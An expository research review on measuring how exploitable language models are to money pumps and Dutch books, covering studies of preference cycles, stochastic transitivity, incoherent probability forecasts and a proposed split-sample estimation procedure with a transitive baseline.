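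In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models write out a probability for each of 300 airports that a traveller might fly to. They measured the overlap between two runs' lists of the five most likely destinations as the number of shared destinations divided by the number that appeared in either list. The average overlap was 0.93 at T = 0.2 and 0.81 at T = 1. The latter could mean that a little under half of the pairs of lists matched exactly and the rest differed by one airport. The main findings also held at T = 0, but temperature significantly changed how concentrated the probabilities were.

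These results help show what a model tends to favour, but they are of little use for estimating how much a bookie could earn. Didenko and colleagues ranked the models against each other, and a very noisy model can keep its place in such a ranking. Trhlik and colleagues excluded answers that changed when the options swapped places, about a fifth of the total in their main experiment, so their test left out much of the noise. They also added up shifts across pairs of countries, which can cancel out if a higher temperature weakens preferences in both directions.

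With one-token answers, a model's ranking is guaranteed to stay the same at every temperature above zero, apart from sampling error. Suppose items A, B and C are worth $10, $9 and $8 to a model, and each dollar is worth 0.5 logits. The model picks A over B 62% of the time at T = 1 and 92% of the time at T = 0.2. Its ranking is the same at both temperatures, but the bookie's best income is five times as high at T = 1. A model with a cycle would also keep the same majority preferences at both temperatures. Ranking the items by total wins might then give a stable order in which the cycle isn't visible.

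## Estimating how exploitable a language model is

To estimate what a bookie could earn from a language model, a researcher needs to know how often the model accepts offers at different prices. Most studies of consistency in language models have instead collected answers to long lists of pairwise choices with no money attached. Those answers show how often a model chooses in a cycle, and sometimes what kind of noise could be responsible. But if a researcher calculates the bookie's income from the same answers that revealed the cycle, the estimate will usually be too high.

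### How often models choose in cycles

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between states of the world. They used 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and presented pairs in both orders. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model to each language model's answers. Every outcome has an average utility μ and a normally distributed error, and the standard deviation σ of that error can differ between outcomes:

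p(A,B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This model always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity (WST) but can fail strong stochastic transitivity (SST), because some pairs are noisier than others.

Mazeika and colleagues also drew random sets of three outcomes and measured how often each model's preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. They take this as a sign that large models have coherent values. The low rate does show that these models are far from guessing, which would produce cycles 25% of the time. But randomly drawn outcomes, such as a parrot and a change in property law, are probably far apart in utility for most models, and noise rarely produces cycles among such options.

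A bookie can also choose which three outcomes to trade. The 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a 0.5% cycle rate would leave more than 100,000 cycles. Many of these would probably involve near ties and might not recur in a new round of answers. The low rate is itself in dispute. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) considers the strength of the original finding contested, citing later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar that found substantial incoherence.

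Song and colleagues tested six versions of Llama 2 and four of Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles, including Tversky's. They wrote the prizes and probabilities in six formats. For every combination of model, gamble set and format, they asked about each pair in both orders with ten random seeds, which gave them 20 answers per pair and 60,000 choices in total. Each answer was a single token.

For each combination, Song and colleagues calculated two Bayes factors, one for the mixture of rankings and one for WST. Each compares how well that transitive model predicts the answers with how well an unrestricted model does, and they counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity. Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 were that low, ten for the mixture of rankings and one for WST. All 11 came from models that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or instructions, and seven came from Llama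 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, so the format may matter as much as the gambles.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old. Position bias may also explain part of their good results. Suppose a model always picks the first gamble. When both orders are pooled, each gamble wins exactly ten of its 20 comparisons, which is what a mixture of evenly balanced rankings would produce. The test would strongly favour the mixture model, and the Bayes factor for WST would be about 1, which counts as inconclusive. A model that ignored the gambles completely would therefore never fail either test. Song and colleagues found that the mixture model gave the best description in most cases, especially for the models without fine-tuning, but they don't report how much position affected the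 answers.

The result most relevant to money-pumping is the one failure of WST, which came from Llama 3 8B Instruct in a case where the mixture model also failed. The mixture model's other nine failures came without substantial evidence against WST, and a single ranking with uneven error rates could explain them.

### Several rankings or uneven noise

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) studied seven newer open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and pedestrians in a scenario where a runaway car had to hit one of them. Each task had 50 items. The researchers asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, several times each.

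Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model fell short of strong stochastic transitivity (SST). For three items ranked A, B, C by overall win rate, the shortfall is the amount by which p(A,C) is below the higher of p(A,B) and p(B,C), or zero if it isn't below. Sampling error alone would produce some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning depends only on the difference in overall win rates, without assuming a logit or probit shape. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the average shortfall in the simulations with that in the real answers.

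The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case. It was still larger when each combination of wording and order was analyzed separately, so pooling different prompts can't be the whole explanation. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the pedestrians.

Chawla and colleagues' result applies only to models with fixed scores plus independent, identically distributed errors, which is how they define random utility models. It doesn't support their conclusion that no single utility function, however noisy, could produce these answers. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted also has one average utility per outcome, but it can fail SST because its errors differ in size.

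A bookie would find it more useful to know how often majority choices form a cycle, but Chawla and colleagues don't report this. In one example they show, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, which violates WST in the observed answers. But 50 items contain 19,600 sets of three, so one example is little evidence of how common such cycles are, or of whether this one would appear again in new answers.

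To explain the failures of SST, they propose a mixture of up to five rankings. For each comparison, the model draws a ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, which is a lapse rate in the sense used earlier, and otherwise follows the logit formula with that ranking's utilities:

p(A,B) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(uₖA − uₖB)))]

The researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the hidden answers. They did this five times, so every pair was hidden once. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking with logit errors, with or without lapses. The improvement was largest for pedestrians and half-lives. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on pedestrians.

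Factual questions produced several rankings too. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but in the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, two rankings with a combined weight of 41% put it third among the 50 cities, while the most common ranking put it 41st. If a model judged the value of goods this way, a bookie could exploit it without a cycle by offering the overvalued item at a high price, and could expect the model to accept about two times in five.

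The better predictions don't show that the models really have several rankings, because Chawla and colleagues didn't test the mixture against a single ranking whose noise varies from pair to pair. They also acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings. But a bookie may not need to know which explanation is right, since a model that keeps drawing new rankings can keep paying fees, just as a noisy one can.

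### Cycles that don't repeat

Suppose a model is indifferent between A, B and C, and a researcher asks about each pair once. The answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time. The researcher might then report that a bookie could have collected three fees.

But a bookie has to make the offers again, and the model chooses afresh each time. Ignoring the small effect of the fee, the model accepts the first swap half the time, the first two a quarter of the time, and all three an eighth of the time. If the bookie stops at the first refusal, they collect an average of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875 fees. A bookie who had never seen the cycle would earn the same, so knowing about it doesn't help. Counting three fees overstates the bookie's average income by a factor of more than three.

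Repeating the questions makes false cycles less likely, but searching through more items makes them more likely. With ten items there are 120 sets of three, each with two possible cycles. Suppose the researcher asks an indifferent model about each pair five times. The chance that the model picks a given option at least four times out of five is 6/32. The chance that this happens on all three links of a given cycle is about 0.7%, so among 240 possible cycles the researcher should expect one or two with at least 80% support on every link. If the bookie replays one of these, the model will accept each swap only half the time.

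Andrews suggests that researchers could use a second model to invent new choice problems based on the results of earlier ones. This should find inconsistencies efficiently, but it would make the overestimate worse if the researchers measured profit on the same answers that guided the search. To avoid this, they would need to ask the most promising questions again and count only the new answers.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

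Tests based on betting have the same problem. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bookie a profit. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a bookie can construct one exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution agrees with all of them. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, and will trade at those odds. The bookie sells it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bookie collects $1.20 and pays out $1, for a profit of 20 cents. If the stake is each ticket's $1 payout, the total stake is $2 and the profit is 10 cents per dollar staked.

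Now suppose that the model's answer to each question is 40% or 60% with equal probability, so both answers average 50%. A quarter of the time both answers are 60%, and the bookie sells both tickets. A quarter of the time both are 40%, and the bookie makes the same profit by buying them. Otherwise the answers add up to 100% and there is no Dutch book. The average profit is 5 cents per dollar staked, even though the average answers are coherent.

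This happens with any set of events. If the bets are fixed, the guaranteed profit is a straight-line function of the stated probabilities, because those probabilities affect only the total price of the tickets. A bookie who chooses the bets after hearing the answers gets the highest of many such lines, which is a convex function (one that bends upwards). By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Noisy answers can therefore raise the average measured profit above what the model's average answers would allow, but can't lower it below that.

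The bookie can collect the extra 5 cents of profit if the model has to honour the odds it has just stated. But if the bookie has to choose the bets before asking for new odds, selling both tickets brings in an average of $1 and pays out $1, so the profit disappears.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured Dutch-book profits for 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked how likely it was that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They used four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. Each model answered each question in a separate session, without access to its other answers. They then used linear programming to find the set of bets with the highest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. Across all their experiments, they collected 365,100 answers about 100 combinations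 of stock and date.

One particularly incoherent set of answers shows how the bets work. The model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other, although the two parts add up to only 78.33%. The bookie buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event, which guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The three answers equal 24, 23 and 49 sixtieths, so the model was probably counting past days and miscounted.

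The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundred times as much. Rounding in the answers could account for at most 0.005 cents. The models' accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models still tended to be more accurate.

To see how much of the profit came from noise, Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times and averaged the answers before looking for a Dutch book. The profit fell, as expected, but only modestly, because the model had given the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions and there was little noise to remove. For this model, most of the incoherence is stable, and convexity adds little to the estimate.

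That result may not apply to the other 14 models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15, and the others answered each question only once in the comparison. Mistral Small 3.2 may give the same incoherent answers every time, or its answers may vary a lot from one session to the next. Its 19.9 cents would be a fair estimate of what a bookie could earn by trading at the stated odds. To learn what a bookie could earn with bets chosen in advance, a researcher would have to ask the questions again.

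The choice of events also affects the result. Adding an event to the list cannot reduce the highest guaranteed profit, because the bookie can ignore it. To separate this effect from the difficulty of the questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of equal length and found more incoherence when the events had closer logical links. The average difference was about 0.1 cents per dollar staked for events involving two stocks and 0.2 cents for events on two days.

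Changes to the prompt had larger effects. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once reduced the profit almost to the level of rounding error. Adding an irrelevant note could increase it about tenfold. In the most damaging notes, the user reported a gut feeling of 70% or said they were feeling optimistic. A bookie who could add text to the prompt might therefore create incoherence instead of searching for it.

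Andrews and Sarkar treat these profits as a measure of incoherence, since nobody can trade on the forecasts. The profits also leave out the cost of asking the model questions. On a total stake of $100, a bookie would earn about 21 cents from GPT-OSS-120B. At 3 cents a question, the 14 questions would cost 42 cents, so the bookie would lose money unless the model accepted larger bets.

Language models seem much easier to exploit when they answer related questions in separate chats. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave three models 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions on topics such as politics and technology. The scenarios tested three rules: the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 100%, a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one within it, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. When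 the models answered in separate chats, a bookie could make a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

These rates don't measure how much money a bookie could make. If a model assigns probabilities of 50% and 51% to two descriptions of the same event, the bookie can make a Dutch book, but earns only 1 cent on a pair of tickets that each pay $1. Small random differences between chats could cause a gap that size. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can follow the rules of probability but have no lasting record of their earlier answers. If the same is true of preferences, a bookie would do better by opening a new session for every offer.

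### From recorded answers to trades

Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that the architecture of language models makes them exploitable in principle. He says any system that predicts the next word is guaranteed to give incoherent probabilities and have intransitive preferences, so a bookie can always make a Dutch book or a money pump against it.

This seems too strong as a claim about majority preferences. A model could give each option a score that stays the same across questions, and choose by the softmax rule. It would still be a next-word predictor, but its majority preferences would always follow the order of the scores. A bookie could profit from its random errors, but not at temperature zero. Even if Goldstein is right that a bookie can always make some profit from real models, that profit might not cover the cost of making offers.

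Andrews reports that Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper observed in 2025 that Dutch books and money pumps can directly exploit language models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences, and that they proposed correcting the models' outputs after generation. A correction that made every choice follow one fixed ranking would prevent a loop of swaps between items, but it might not prevent overcharging.

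A recorded cycle also leaves out much of a real trade, such as the fee and the fact that the model can see its earlier swaps. The model may accept swaps because it tends to agree to any offer, which would make it easy to exploit but wouldn't show that its preferences are cyclic.

### A procedure with a transitive baseline

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by testing priced offers and keeping the search for a pump separate from the estimate of its income. Each offer should be a choice between two packages. To test whether the model would pay 10 cents to swap C for B, the researcher asks it to choose between C plus 10 cents and B. This describes the same trade without asking the model to agree to anything. The researcher should present the packages in each order equally often. If a real bookie could control the order, the estimate should instead use the order that favours the bookie.

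The researcher then divides the answers to each question into two halves, with the same number from each order in both. The first half serves only to choose the loop and the fees. The second half gives the acceptance rates for that loop. If these are a, b and c, the fee is f for every swap, and the bookie repeats refused offers, the loop takes an average of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c offers. If each offer costs k, the bookie's income per offer is:

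3f / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c) − k

This figure includes money that the bookie would make from noise alone. To estimate that amount, the researcher fits a transitive chooser to the same answers, with one money value for each item and the same amount of noise as the model. The simulated chooser should also have the model's lapses and position bias, and more noise on some pairs if the answers show it. Otherwise, failures of SST like those that Chawla and colleagues found could be mistaken for cycles. The researcher simulates the chooser's answers many times and applies the same search and pricing to each set. The bookie's total income from the model shows how exploitable the model is, and the difference between that and the income from the simulated chooser shows how much the cycle contributes.

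Suppose a model can hold any one of ten gift cards. It is indifferent between them, except that it prefers card A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 30 cents. One dollar changes its logit gap by 1, so its noise scale is $1 at a temperature of 1 and 10 cents at a temperature of 0.1. The bookie charges 10 cents a swap and spends 3 cents on each offer.

There are 90 possible swaps between ten cards. The researcher tests each swap 40 times at each temperature, which takes 3,600 questions per temperature. Each half then has 20 answers per swap. The ten cards form 240 possible loops, counting both directions.

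At a temperature of 1, the model accepts an ordinary swap 47.5% of the time and a swap in its cycle 55% of the time. In the first half of the data, the model answers 60 times in total on the three swaps of the real cycle and accepts 33 times on average. But there are so many other loops that about one of them will have at least 39 acceptances by luck. The real cycle reaches 39 only about 8% of the time, so the researcher will probably choose the wrong loop.

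At an acceptance rate of 39 in 60, the bookie would appear to earn about 6.5 cents an offer before costs. In the second half of the data, an ordinary loop averages only 28.5 acceptances, and its true income is 4.8 cents an offer. The bookie would earn the same amount from a transitive chooser who has the same noise and is indifferent between all ten cards. The researcher would correctly conclude that this loop earns the bookie 1.8 cents an offer after costs, and that all of this income comes from noise.

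At a temperature of 0.1, the model accepts the swaps in its cycle 88% of the time and ordinary swaps 27% of the time. The real cycle now averages 53 acceptances out of 60 and an ordinary loop averages 16, so the researcher will find the cycle easily. The best approach is therefore to search near zero and then estimate the income at the temperature the model will actually use. The table gives the bookie's true average income per offer from the real cycle, after the 3-cent cost, and compares it with the income from the transitive chooser:

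| Temperature | Fee per swap | Model with the cycle | Transitive chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cents | 2.5 cents | 1.8 cents |
| 1 | The best fee for each | 32.0 cents | 24.8 cents |
| 0.1 | 10 cents | 5.8 cents | −0.3 cents |
| 0.1 | The best fee for each | 12.6 cents | −0.2 cents |

At a temperature of 1, the bookie would earn most of the income even without the cycle. At 0.1, the bookie loses money on the transitive chooser at any fee, so only the cycle makes trading profitable. Reporting only the figures at 0.1 would understate how exploitable the model is, because a bookie who sets the best fee earns more than twice as much from it at a temperature of 1.

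The bookie may also have to pay for the search. The first half of the questions at a temperature of 1 would cost $54. With a 10-cent fee, the cycle adds so little that the bookie would need more than 7,000 further offers to recover that amount, and would probably have chosen the wrong loop. If the bookie could run the same model at temperature zero, they would need to test each swap only once, which would cost $2.70 in total. The model would accept the three swaps in the cycle and refuse the other 87.

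This shortcut works only with one-token answers, because a lower temperature can reverse the majority choices of a model that reasons in writing. Some providers also don't let researchers set the temperature, as was the case for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models in Andrews and Sarkar's study. For these models, the researcher has to search for cycles and price them at the provider's setting, with enough repetitions to distinguish real cycles from those that appear by chance. The pricing should cover both fresh sessions and continuing conversations, since a model that keeps paying when it sees each offer separately may stop when it can see its previous trades.
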